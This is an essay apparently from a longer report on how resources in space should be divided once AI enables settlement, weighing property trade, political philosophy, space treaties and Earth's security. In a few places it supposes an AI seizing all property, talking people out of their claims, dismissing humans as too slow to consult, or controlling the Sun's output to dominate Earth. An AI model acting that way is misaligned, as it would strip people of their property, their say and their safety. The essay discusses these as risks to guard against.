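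In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib defend free trade in claims on distant galaxies. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first, and that governments can break up firms that become too powerful. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie once had enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They also see a drawback to dividing space equally among everyone, since a buyer would have to strike a deal with each of many small owners, any of whom could hold out for more. Goldstein and Salib think medium-sized holdings usually work best, even if they go to whoever seizes them first.

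Holdouts seem a minor problem for galaxies. Two-fifths of a galaxy like the Milky Way is 80 billion stars, so few projects would need to combine thousands of claims. The comparison with oil and steel is imperfect because competitors could drill new wells and build new mills, but nobody can make another galaxy. Even if trade delivered the galaxies to the same users, who got paid would depend on who owned them at the start. Buyers would have to pay the woman in Lisbon if everyone began with a claim, but the money would go to the owners of the fastest probes if those probes took everything.

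Other proposals would slow sales down. The *AI 2040* supplement considers a waiting period before people can sell. It also considers releasing 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. One critic would allocate only the resources within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and leave each further 1,000 light-years to a later contest or civic process. The first allocation would include roughly ten million stars, or one for every thousand people, which is a tiny share of the at least 10^18 stars within reach.

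Waiting would give the woman time to find out whether she wanted galaxies, which matters if Forethought is right that reflection could make linear views more common. She would also get a better price if the buyers had grown relatively richer by then. But anyone who made copies of themselves, or raised thousands of loyal children, could collect more than their share in the next round. Counting all of a person's copies as one claimant would prevent this for copies, but treating children that way is harder to justify.

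### If property rights do not last

If an AI or a dictator took everything, a claim on a galaxy would be worthless, and so would the money from selling it. The woman would then have lost nothing by being excluded. Lermen's objection lowers what a claim is worth now in proportion to how likely such a seizure is. If she could sell a claim for $5,050 in a world where property lasts, and the chance of that world is one in ten, the prospect of a claim is worth about $505 to her now.

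Property on Earth might also survive when claims in space did not, because courts and police can reach a house in Lisbon much more easily than a galaxy. In that case, she would be better off selling early in exchange for Earth assets, leaving the buyer with the risk. A settler's promise to do something for her later would be much less safe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that news that a partner in Andromeda was cheating would take about 2 million years to arrive.

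Buyers with linear preferences might not pay much less for a doubtful claim than for a secure one. The woman in the earlier example, who had a very faint wish for more happy lives, kept her first million units of resources and spent the rest on that cause. If she had a billion units and her spending had only a one in ten chance of achieving anything, she would keep about 3.2 million and still put more than 99% into the cause. Doubts about property rights would lower her offer substantially only if she had a safer way to pursue the same aim, such as buying stars closer to home.

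A very low price could make the sale insecure. If a few people bought the reachable universe for less than 1% of the world's wealth, a later government might call the deal unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. Buyers who foresaw this would have a reason to pay more than the minimum sellers would accept.

Lermen's warning that an AI could talk people out of their property strengthens the case for inalienable shares. If the law recognised no sale, the woman could not lose her galaxies by signing a contract she didn't understand. But she would give up whatever she could have sold them for, and she would be protected only as long as whoever controlled the galaxies kept recognising her share.

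## Whether people who consume nothing there should still have a say

If the settlers took every galaxy within reach and then paid the woman in Lisbon the best price anyone would have offered for her share, she could no longer complain that she had got too little, but she could still complain that nobody had asked her. A city council that sold a public park and sent each resident a fair share of the proceeds would hear the same complaint, even from people who never went there.

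The third premise, that people lose only what they would have used, addresses only the first complaint. If the second complaint has any merit, excluding people can wrong them even if they have no use for a galaxy and no interest in selling one.

Two cases help to test this. In the first, settlers fill a galaxy so far away that nothing they do can ever affect Earth, which is true of most galaxies that fast probes could reach. In the second, a few companies or AIs have filled the Solar System with factories and solar collectors. The Solar System isn't distant, but the settlement of other stars would start there, and whoever ran that industry could change how much sunlight reached Earth.

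### Enough, and as good

One way to dismiss the second complaint is to argue that nobody has a right to more than enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this the doctrine of sufficiency and restated it in *On Inequality* (2015). He thought everyone should have enough money, and that once everyone did, it would hardly matter if some had more. In a 1987 essay, he imagined ten people who each need five units of medicine to survive, when there are only 40 units. If the medicine were split equally, all ten would die, but eight could survive if they got five units each.

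According to a review of *On Inequality*, Frankfurt thought people had enough if they could reasonably find their lives satisfying. The woman in Lisbon easily meets that standard, so on his view she has no complaint about the size of her share.

John Locke's theory of property supports the same conclusion. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that people may take unowned land by working on it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Taking land but leaving as much as others can use harms them no more than drinking from a river and leaving them the rest. Settlers who took the galaxies but left the Solar System to 10 billion people would leave each of them 2,000 times the power the whole world uses now.

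The river is an imperfect comparison, because the settlers might leave no galaxies for anyone who later wanted one. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), avoided this kind of problem by asking only whether taking a thing leaves other people worse off than if it had stayed unowned. The woman would never have reached the isolated galaxy, so by Nozick's test its settlers do not wrong her.

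The answer depends heavily on the comparison Nozick chose. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, describes rival theories that treat natural resources nobody produced as good luck that everyone should share equally. Galaxies are about as clear an example as there is, since no human made them. If everyone starts with an equal claim, the settlers take something from the woman even if she would never have used it, and they owe her at least what she could have sold it for.

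These theories disagree about how much she should get, but none of them shows that she needs no part in the decision. Frankfurt didn't try to show this, and the review reports that he insisted his arguments had no political implications. To use his doctrine against the second complaint, one has to add that political power, like money, matters only for what it gets people. Few would accept that in ordinary politics. A rich man has a grievance if the government strikes him off the electoral roll, even if his party wins and his taxes fall.

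Even the first complaint is harder to dismiss in the industrial Solar System, because the woman has enough only while the owners let her have it. She could reasonably be dissatisfied with her life when her sunlight depends on strangers' goodwill.

### Standing as an equal

Anderson argues that two people are equals if each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other could accept, and if both take it for granted that they will consult each other. She rejects the idea that equality is mainly about who has how much, pointing out that egalitarian movements fought hierarchies in which some people gave orders and others had to obey.

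Applied to space, her argument needs three premises:

1. The people who stay on Earth and the people who send the probes ought to stand as equals.
2. Taking the galaxies permanently is the kind of act that people must justify to their equals.
3. Justifying an act to equals involves consulting them, so paying them afterwards is not sufficient.

If all three are true, launching without asking everyone else wrongs them, no matter how generous the launchers are later. Anderson writes that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression", and a moon given by a friendly billionaire would be a private satisfaction.

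The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because people do many things without consulting the world, including some that are permanent. Only one party could be the first to climb Everest, and nobody voted on which. But the climbers left the mountain for others to climb, whereas the settlers would take almost everything that anyone from Earth could ever reach.

Anderson's theory wouldn't entitle the woman to a galaxy of her own. Anderson argues that society need not give people every ability they might want, such as skill at cards, because a bad card player can still be an equal citizen, and the same is true of someone without a galaxy. Citizens need enough food, education and medical care to take part in society as equals, but they need exactly the same number of votes. Anderson is therefore closer to Frankfurt on goods than one might expect. She also wants the guarantee to last a lifetime,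 so that nobody can lose their standing through one bad choice, and so a woman who sold her claim on a galaxy would keep her vote.

Distance limits how long the argument applies. Anderson is writing about people who live together in a democratic community, and the settlers of the isolated galaxy will eventually share nothing with Earth. But everyone involved still lives around one star when the probes leave, so the woman should have a say before the launch. Afterwards, she has little basis for one. In the industrial Solar System, she keeps her right to a say because the relationship continues.

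*Democracy and Social Equality*, a journal article, describes research on how democracy makes rulers the agents of the people they rule, which means they act on the people's behalf and have to answer to them. This helps explain why the moment of launch matters. Settlers could leave with instructions from Earth, but once they were out of contact, nobody on Earth could hold them to account.

Powerful AIs, or settlers who had greatly enhanced their own minds, might think biological people too slow to be worth consulting. Anderson allows a community to ignore people only if they have shown they can't communicate competently or won't discuss things fairly. Even then, the community must give them a chance to win back their place. Being slower than a machine shouldn't be enough to disqualify the woman, particularly if she has an AI to advise her.

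### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom offers a different reason to give these people a say. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination, and its absence non-domination. One of his later examples is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, lets her do almost anything she likes, but Pettit considers her unfree because the law of the time allows Torvald to change his mind.

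Torvald is a good example of the minimal generosity that Bostrom and colleagues hope for. A rich owner can give the woman in Lisbon everything she wants and still dominate her. Pettit's argument requires only that people have a right not to live under unchecked power and that the owners of space would hold such power over people on Earth.

The second premise is false for the isolated galaxy. Its settlers cannot tax the woman, shade her house or even insult her, so they cannot dominate her, however many stars they own. Non-domination is therefore no reason to give her a say over what they do there.

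The premise is very plausible in the industrial Solar System. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that a country or company that seized the Solar System's unclaimed resources could outgrow and dominate all the others without any military action. On Pettit's view, that domination would be wrong whether or not the owner physically threatened Earth.

The remedy would be a check on the owners. Courts, elections and the right to challenge their decisions would help, as would an independent supply of energy, but owning a star in Andromeda would not. Pettit doesn't think each person should be able to block any decision. A person with that power could demand concessions from everyone else.

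### Who counts as affected

Many democrats believe that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The principle rests on the premises that voting exists to protect people's interests and that people can't rely on others to protect those interests.

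Goodin noticed that giving a vote only to the people a decision affects is circular, because who is affected can depend on how the vote comes out. If a committee of settlers votes to keep all the galaxies, people on Earth are as well off as before, so the committee can claim that its decision didn't affect them and that they needed no vote. If it votes to share the galaxies instead, the decision affects everybody, and people on Earth should have had a vote.

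He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision could have affected. Since the people at almost any meeting could in principle decide something that affects almost anyone, he concluded that nearly everybody in the world should, ideally, have a vote on nearly everything.

On this wide reading, the woman has a right to a say over the isolated galaxy before the probes leave, because the committee could have given her a share to sell or spent the launch energy on something she wanted. Her right ends when the galaxy's settlers no longer have any option that could affect her. The narrow reading counts only the effects of what the committee actually decides, so she might never have had that right. On both readings, she has a say over industry in the Solar System that changes her sunlight.

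Nozick objected to the principle that people should have a say in decisions that deeply affect them. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will deeply affect all of them, but they don't get a vote because the decision is hers. The objection has less force here because nobody yet has the right to decide alone what happens to the galaxies. Settlers could use it only after showing that the galaxies were already theirs.

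Moral concerns make the principle harder to apply. The woman may badly want nobody in the isolated galaxy to suffer. If that counts as one of her interests, the settlers' behaviour affects her for ever, even though she will never learn of it. But by the same reasoning, a religious neighbour's wish that she would go to church would give him a say in whether she goes. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes external preferences, because they concern how other people live, and argued against counting them. Excluding them all seems too strict when the wish is to prevent cruelty. However, the victims' own interest in not suffering is a better reason to act on that wish, and it applies whether or not anybody on Earth cares.

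The principle that everyone affected should have a say could also leave the people who appeal to it heavily outvoted. If everyone affected had one vote, including the 10^35 biological people who might one day live around the reachable stars, the 10 billion people on Earth would cast one vote in every 10^25. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people power in proportion to their stake in a decision. That would give people on Earth even less say over distant galaxies but a great deal over the Solar System, where they might have more at stake than anyone else.

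### Payment for a shared risk

People who will never visit a distant galaxy may already have borne some of the risk involved in reaching it. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to make self-copying spacecraft possible, and think creating such AI could kill everyone. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk without having agreed to it, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well.

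They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider paying people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm itself. If the girl dies in a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or be paid, so any payment has to come in the futures where she survives.

By a rough calculation, the payment could be large. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so they would value avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $130,000. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1,000 trillion, twice the world's total wealth in early 2026. Using an American figure for everyone is generous, and nobody knows the true risk. But if wealth grew a hundredfold, this sum would be only about 2% of it.

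The argument applies equally to the isolated galaxy and the Solar System, because the debt arises from the danger of the journey's first step, not from what the settlers do later. Money, or medicine that kept the girl young, would be enough compensation, so the argument doesn't show that she should receive part of a galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging people for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits, could discourage useful experiments.

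It also doesn't obviously cover the woman in Lisbon. Bostrom and colleagues would compensate everyone who is alive during the transition or could be harmed by it. She is 140 years old and lives a few centuries from now, so she may well have been born after the danger had passed. If so, she could inherit what her parents were owed, but her own claim would need a different argument.

Compensation also doesn't address her second complaint. A company that exposes a village to a dangerous chemical and then pays everyone fairly has still risked their lives without asking them.

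### What space law settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already contains some of these ideas. It requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and calls this activity "the province of all mankind". It allows any state to explore space freely but bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of it. The treaty covers outer space in general, so in principle its rules extend to other stars.

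But they don't give anyone a vote or specify how to share the benefits. Töpfer (2026), in *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, was still working towards a comprehensive interpretation of the clause almost sixty years after the treaty opened for signature. Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban on national claims stops a company from owning part of a planet. If every state may use space freely but none has to share, the treaty might in practice favour whoever has the fastest probes.

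The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, goes further by making the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and banning anyone, including companies and private individuals, from owning resources still in the ground. Its members promise to set up an international system for managing those resources when mining is about to become feasible. That system must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that helped explore the Moon.

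These rules would be a good start for an industrial Solar System, since they also cover the other planets and the asteroids. But they don't apply beyond the Solar System, and few countries have accepted them. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty and only 17 to the Moon Agreement.

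Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a campaigning report against private ownership of space, traces the agreement's failure partly to the L5 Society, an American group that wanted to colonise space. The society helped keep the United States out of the agreement in 1980, and other countries with space programmes stayed out too. In 2015, the United States passed a law supporting its citizens' commercial recovery of space resources, and a 2020 presidential order rejected the idea that space is a global commons.

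The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed later in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself a national claim to territory. By January 2026, 61 countries had joined, according to *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026). UN meetings continue, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space* shows delegates making time for a working group on space resource law.

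The accords are not legally binding, and a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. A government that gave notice today could launch probes a year from now without breaking the treaty, and a later ruling could not bring them back. Forethought therefore suggests that new space laws include a clause making travel beyond the Solar System, or ownership of anything there, depend on international agreement. It thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, since governments consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

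### A settlement that asks everyone

In *Afterwards*, a short story from *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill imagines what asking everyone might look like. India and China come close to war in the early twenty-second century while racing to build human-level AI. A campaigner named Adya Li helps bring about peace, then persuades the world not to rush into space. She wants everyone to discuss what to do with it while they still live on one planet and before anyone does anything irreversible.

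People agree to leave alone any galaxy with even a 1% chance of developing advanced life naturally, which protects a third of the 20 billion they could affect. They divide the rest equally among Earth's 12 billion inhabitants, so each person gets about 1.1 galaxies. A long period of debate and trade, called the Reflection, follows. Specially trained AIs make rapid progress in moral philosophy, but no argument convinces everybody.

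Three main groups emerge. The largest, the Alliance, lets its members live as they like, and some of them plan to sculpt clouds of gas or build new Earths. The Psychonauts upload themselves, trade for almost half of the most distant available galaxies and search for better kinds of happiness. The smallest group, the Ecologists, stay behind and restore the forests. By the time of the story, only 200 million people live on Earth.

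Of the groups in the story, the Ecologists most resemble the woman in Lisbon, but even they plan to keep the Sun burning with brown dwarfs (small failed stars) from other star systems. More importantly, they had the same say and the same initial share as everyone else, so nobody had to predict who would want to stay.

The story answers both complaints, at least for the people alive when the agreement is made. It is much less helpful on how to reach such an agreement. In the story, peace is established first, nobody acts alone while the world deliberates, and the AIs give honest moral advice. A single country that launched early would spoil the arrangement, and it would probably benefit from doing so.

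### Other claimants

MacAskill's settlement gives everyone on Earth a say, but nobody else. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that this could be a mistake. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of alien civilisations, superintelligent AIs, whoever runs the computer simulation we may be living in, or a god. A host could exist in several ways. For example, the universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

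The host may have norms, and Bostrom thinks humanity could have both moral and selfish reasons to respect them. He compares us to a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment who wants the window shut when everyone else wants it open. A strong traveller could shut it anyway, but probably shouldn't. Insisting that human norms must prevail everywhere might be even more arrogant, because we are weak newcomers.

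He extends the point to voting. A cosmic order might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each joule of available energy, or give more votes to civilisations that arrived earlier. He argues that we shouldn't pick whichever system seems fairest to us and insist on it whatever the cosmic order turns out to be. An equal division among 12 billion humans is one such system.

The argument is very speculative. Nobody knows whether the host exists or what it wants, and one could invent a host to support almost any policy. The argument also concerns humanity's claims against outsiders, so if people from Earth are going to settle some galaxies anyway, the host's existence wouldn't justify a few of them deciding this without consulting the others. It would, however, weaken the case for dividing up everything in advance.

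MacAskill's rule for protecting alien life is a sincere attempt at modesty, but it could still fall short. It opens about 13 billion galaxies to settlement, each with less than a 1% chance of developing advanced life. If the chance in each were just under 1%, people would settle around 130 million galaxies that would otherwise have produced their own civilisations.

Bostrom also thinks human values may make us good neighbours, because people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. That preference shows that extra galaxies are worth less to them than the first, but they could still always want more.

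Future settlers have a less speculative claim. Millions of generations may live in a galaxy that people on Earth see only as a smudge through a telescope. In 1960, the UN General Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and it is hard to see why a people should lose that right by living further away. If Anderson is right that equals must justify their actions to one another, Earth's voters must justify their rules to settlers too. On Pettit's view, Earth would in turn be dominating the settlers if it held a permanent veto over how they live.

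Before launch, people on Earth could still set conditions that the settlers would have good reason to accept, such as a ban on torture or a right to leave. A rule that every settlement must follow the most common religion in Lisbon would be much harder to justify to the settlers.

Designing settlers to agree with the rules wouldn't solve this. Bostrom gives the example of parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee that choice. They might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy, and people who program minds for a distant galaxy have a similar reason to hold back.

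### A vote, a veto or ownership

A say can mean a vote, a veto or ownership. Someone with a vote takes part in a collective decision and may lose. Someone with a veto can stop a decision that everyone else supports. An owner can use a resource, keep others out of it and perhaps sell it, all without anyone's agreement. The arguments support different combinations of these.

| Argument | A galaxy that can never affect Earth | An industrial Solar System |
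|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Nothing | Secure access to enough |
| Nozick's version of Locke | Nothing | Compensation for anyone left worse off |
| Equal shares of natural resources | Ownership, or its value | Ownership, or its value |
| Relational equality | A vote before launch | A lasting vote |
| Non-domination | Nothing | A lasting vote, the right to challenge decisions, and a shared veto over threats to Earth |
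| Affected interests, narrow reading | Nothing, unless the decision gives people a share | A lasting vote |
| Affected interests, wide reading | A vote before launch | A lasting vote |
| Risk compensation | Payment to those who bore the risk | Payment to those who bore the risk |

None of them supports a veto for each person. If 10 billion people each had a veto, and each had only a one in a billion chance of using it, the probability that nobody would use theirs is about 1 in 22,000. Individual vetoes would amount to a ban on settlement, because the person most opposed could block it. A veto that Earth's people held jointly, and could use only against projects that endangered them, would avoid this.

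Bostrom and colleagues point out that a digital person could make thousands of copies that would all vote the same way. A society would then have to deny some people an equal vote, restrict the creation of new people, or let those who can afford the most copies win. They mention one form of unequal voting, in which a person's copies and children split that person's vote. Biological people would then keep their share of the total vote however fast the software population grew, but a woman with many children would leave each of them only a small fraction of a vote.

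A single vote among 10 billion would almost never change the result, and the woman in Lisbon might not bother to cast hers, but she could still gain from everyone having a vote. If most people on Earth wanted to ban cruelty in every settlement, they could vote to do so before the first launch. If each person instead owned two-fifths of a galaxy, that majority could ban cruelty only in the galaxies they kept or sold on that condition.

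## Whether an Earth that gives up space would stay safe

A ban on cruelty in distant settlements would protect the people who live there, but people on Earth may need protection too. The woman in Lisbon could keep her house, her income and her vote and still die if somebody blocked Earth's sunlight or launched a heavy object at the planet. To prevent that, she may need some power over what others do in space, even if she wants nothing from space herself.

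### Whoever holds the Sun

An Earth that gave up space would face the greatest danger from within the solar system. A company or AI that captured only 1% of the Sun's output would have over 20 million times the power of all the sunlight falling on Earth. It could build more weapons, or more of anything else, than everyone on Earth combined.

It could also do serious harm by accident. Solar collectors orbiting closer to the Sun than Earth could shade the planet. If they caught 3% of the Sun's light, evenly in all directions, Earth would get 3% less. By the two methods used earlier for waste heat, that would cool the planet by roughly 2 to 5 °C. For comparison, the last ice age was only about 6 °C colder than the centuries before industrialization.

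The owner would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth, so even minimal generosity would be enough to keep it safe. But Earth's climate would then depend on that generosity for as long as the collectors stayed in orbit.

People on Earth might not get much warning. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for turning Mercury into solar collectors, each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. The work takes 31 years, but machines mine 99% of the material in the last four. For most of that time, the project could pass for an ordinary mining business. A short head start would also be very valuable. If capacity doubled every year, a rival who began five years later would have 1/32 of the leader's capacity until the leader ran out of room to grow.

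Defence may not be easy at short range either. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, transport and tracking already favour attackers in space conflict, though defensive technology and tactics could offset this. Goodman is writing about today's space forces, and a planet is much harder to destroy than a satellite, but whoever owned the Sun's output would have far better weapons than today's.

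### What conquest from another star would take

Distance helps the defender. Space is defence-dominant if holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, asks whether this would be true for two civilisations that each use every star in their own galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. If the defender has the advantage, attacking won't be worthwhile, so there should be little violence.

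An extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains why invaders are at a disadvantage. An invading ship can't count on any help slowing down at its destination, so it must carry its own braking fuel. With the best fusion fuel and a perfect engine, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 2 kilograms of fuel to stop each kilogram of ship, and at half the speed of light roughly 500 kilograms. The attacker would first have to accelerate all that fuel, and the ships that arrived would face the industry of an entire star system.

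A missile doesn't have to slow down before it reaches Earth. At half the speed of light, each kilogram has 1.4 × 10^16 joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to about three megatons of TNT. A 20,000-tonne missile at that speed would hit Earth with about as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The Sun emits that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

Defenders could scatter dust in the missile's path, since at that speed a single gram would strike it with the energy of 3,000 tonnes of TNT. But they would have to do this far from Earth, which would require sensors and industry across the outer Solar System, so people who controlled only their own planet could do very little.

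Defenders could have the advantage in space when machines fight, and space could still be dangerous for biological people. A swarm of solar collectors can spread out, dodge attacks and replace its losses, whereas Earth follows a predictable path and its people are irreplaceable. Killing them would not give an attacker control of the Sun if machines still guarded it, but threatening to kill them might persuade their defenders to surrender.

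The size of the defender's advantage also matters. Suppose an attacker had to use five joules for every joule the defender used. If Earth's defenders could use the Sun's whole output, they could hold off an attacker with the output of five similar stars, but not six. The table shows how large the advantage would have to be in other cases, assuming both sides put all their energy into the war.

| What Earth's defenders control | Attacker | Advantage needed to hold out |
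|---|---|---|
| The sunlight Earth intercepts | Whoever controls the rest of the Sun's output | 2 billion to 1 |
| The Sun's whole output | One similar star | 1 to 1 |
| The Sun's whole output | The 10 million or so stars within 1,000 light-years | 10 million to 1 |
| The Sun's whole output | The Milky Way's 200 billion stars | 200 billion to 1 |

Nobody knows how large the defender's advantage would be, but billions to one seems too much to hope for, especially inside the Solar System, where distance gives little protection. Defence dominance could even hurt an Earth that had let somebody else take the Sun's output, because the new owner would be very hard to dislodge. If people on Earth and their allies held the Solar System themselves, the same advantage would protect them against a single neighbour and perhaps several.

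### Harms that no defence stops

Some dangers would defeat any military defence. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists events that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation, including self-copying machines that hunt down life, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. A sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to contain strange matter, but Stone sees no defence against vacuum decay.

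Our vacuum, the state of the fields that fill empty space, may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If something pushed one small region out of this state, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would form and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody could outrun it, and there would be almost no warning.

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent to 105 researchers, 20 of whom replied. On average, they put the chance that our vacuum is metastable at 46%. If it is, they put the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay at 19%. Answers to the second question were sharply split. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, and some of them argued that nature would already have triggered the decay if anything could. Five answered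 90% or more because they thought sufficiently advanced technology could do anything that physics allows. The sample is small, and some physicists refused to take part for fear that the press would use the results against present-day experiments.

Damon Binder's *Destroying the universe* (2026) estimates about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger the decay deliberately. One route uses the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and needs less than a kilojoule of energy. But someone would have to bring a huge number of Higgs particles together in one exact arrangement, in a space far smaller than an atom, and nobody knows a reliable way to do that. Even making one such particle at the required energy might require an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon. Binder considers success very unlikely with the resources of the Solar System alone.

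Settlement could increase the danger by giving more people the chance to trigger the decay. If settlers filled the Milky Way's 200 billion star systems, and each system had a one in a billion chance of ever triggering it, about 200 of them would do so. Stone concludes that such a catastrophe is effectively certain in the long run if it is possible at all. Somebody might cause one by accident, or on purpose to end enormous suffering.

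That conclusion holds only if settlements choose independently. If they all ran on similar AIs with similar values, they might all refrain. And if physics rules out vacuum decay, adding settlements doesn't make it more likely. Binder estimates a 75% chance that nobody could trigger it deliberately.

If it is possible, Earth is in the worst place. Binder models settlers spreading outwards from our galaxy at the speed of light, with some of them triggering decay as soon as they arrive. A bubble reaches Earth only if it starts less than halfway to the most distant place that light from Earth can ever reach. That region contains one-eighth of the total volume, so if N is the expected number of triggers in the whole volume, the model gives Earth a survival chance of

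e^(−N/8).

With 40 expected triggers, that is e^(−5), or 0.7%. People who stay on Earth would be at the centre of the region where everyone else runs experiments. About a quarter of the settled galaxies would survive, most of them near the outer edge, where bubbles that start behind them never catch up.

The one-eighth figure also matches Olson's estimate that messages could return to the Milky Way from only one in eight of the galaxies that fast probes reach. A bubble can't travel faster than a message, so if messages from a galaxy can never reach Earth, a bubble that starts there can't destroy Earth.

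### When a small reserve becomes worth taking

Earth could also be safe at first and lose its protection later. In 1868, when few settlers wanted the Black Hills, the United States signed a treaty that guaranteed the land to the Sioux. Six years later an army expedition found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the hills. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

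The Solar System probably contains no raw material that other star systems lack, so how much its neighbours were tempted to take it would depend on what they already had. The Sun would double the holdings of a neighbour with a single star, but add only one part in 200 billion to those of somebody who owned the rest of the Milky Way. Many small neighbours might therefore be more tempted than one enormous one, though Earth would have a better chance of fighting them off. The temptation would also grow as other stars burned out, particularly if people on Earth still had most of the giant planets' fuel.

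Even very reliable protectors become a risk over long periods. If the chance that Earth's protectors turned against it were one in a million each year, Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years under their protection and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. The Solar System's resources could support people on Earth for far longer than that, so their protectors' generosity alone would be a poor guarantee of safety. People on Earth would need either enough strength to deter an attack or a rule that their protectors could not later repeal.

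### Whether Earth would be safest if nobody left

Some writers would avoid these dangers by keeping everyone on Earth. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space makes human extinction more likely. For example, anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argued that settlers would evolve into many species with different minds, religions and politics. Torres expected constant insecurity and war, because these species would have good reason to fear one another and would live too far apart for any central government to keep the peace.

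The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that aggression comes from natural selection, so minds that no longer evolved biologically should lose it. This is the weaker part of his case, because settlers who copy themselves fastest and seize the most stars will become the most numerous. That is also a kind of selection, at least until the empty stars run out.

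Ćirković is more convincing on the practicalities of war. Attackers would have to supply an expedition across light-years, while defenders could concentrate their forces and, if desperate, destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. Billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. He also doubts that anyone could build a weapon that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. Vacuum decay would not need that much energy. But Ćirković called it pure speculation whether our vacuum is metastable, and the later survey suggests that physicists are still far from agreeing.

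Ćirković's arguments also give more reason to expect settlers to be safe than to expect Earth to be. People on Earth could hardly threaten to wreck the Solar System while they were living in it, and if they had given up space, they would have few forces to concentrate. He also argues that if Torres is right that spacefaring factions tend to fight and have terrible weapons, then people who stay on Earth are an easy target for any spacefaring aliens.

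He adds that the argument that diversity leads to war would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, and he blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. A ban on settlement would need an enforcer powerful enough to stop every launch attempt forever, because a single launch could defeat it. But enforcing the ban would be simpler than policing a galaxy, because inspectors would have only one star system to watch.

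However, the ban would not stop a company from shading Earth, which it could do without sending a probe to another star. If aliens exist and vacuum decay is possible, the ban would not stop them from triggering it either. Ćirković warns that staying on Earth also leaves people exposed to asteroids and other natural disasters, but the ban need not apply to the Solar System, where people could build defences against most of them.

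Whether the ban would make Earth safest depends on whether anyone can reliably keep settlers from endangering it. If nobody can, a well-enforced ban probably protects Earth better than settlement would, though people who want the galaxies full of happy lives would lose an enormous amount. Stone would ban interstellar travel only until people had found a way to govern it.

### An enforcer on every probe

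Torres thought the distances were too great for any central government. Forethought agrees that punishment from afar would come too late, and notes that empires on Earth have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. A message to even the nearest star would take over four years. In August 2026, Forethought therefore proposed sending a small government with every probe.

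Each probe that left the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short universal code. Forethought calls this AI a "nightwatchman", after Nozick's name for a state that only protects people, property and contracts. The code would require settlers to respect property rights and forbid them from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise, they could govern themselves however they liked.

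The enforcer would stay more powerful than anyone else in its star system by inspecting large industrial projects and making sure that any new superintelligent AI either shared its aims or was too weak to interfere. It would allow a probe to leave only if the probe carried a copy of the enforcer. It could also prevent a race in which settlers burned up whole stars to launch ever faster probes.

People in different star systems could ask it to enforce their contracts. If the woman in Lisbon sold her claim to a settler in return for something to be delivered later, she would no longer have to rely on the settler's honesty.

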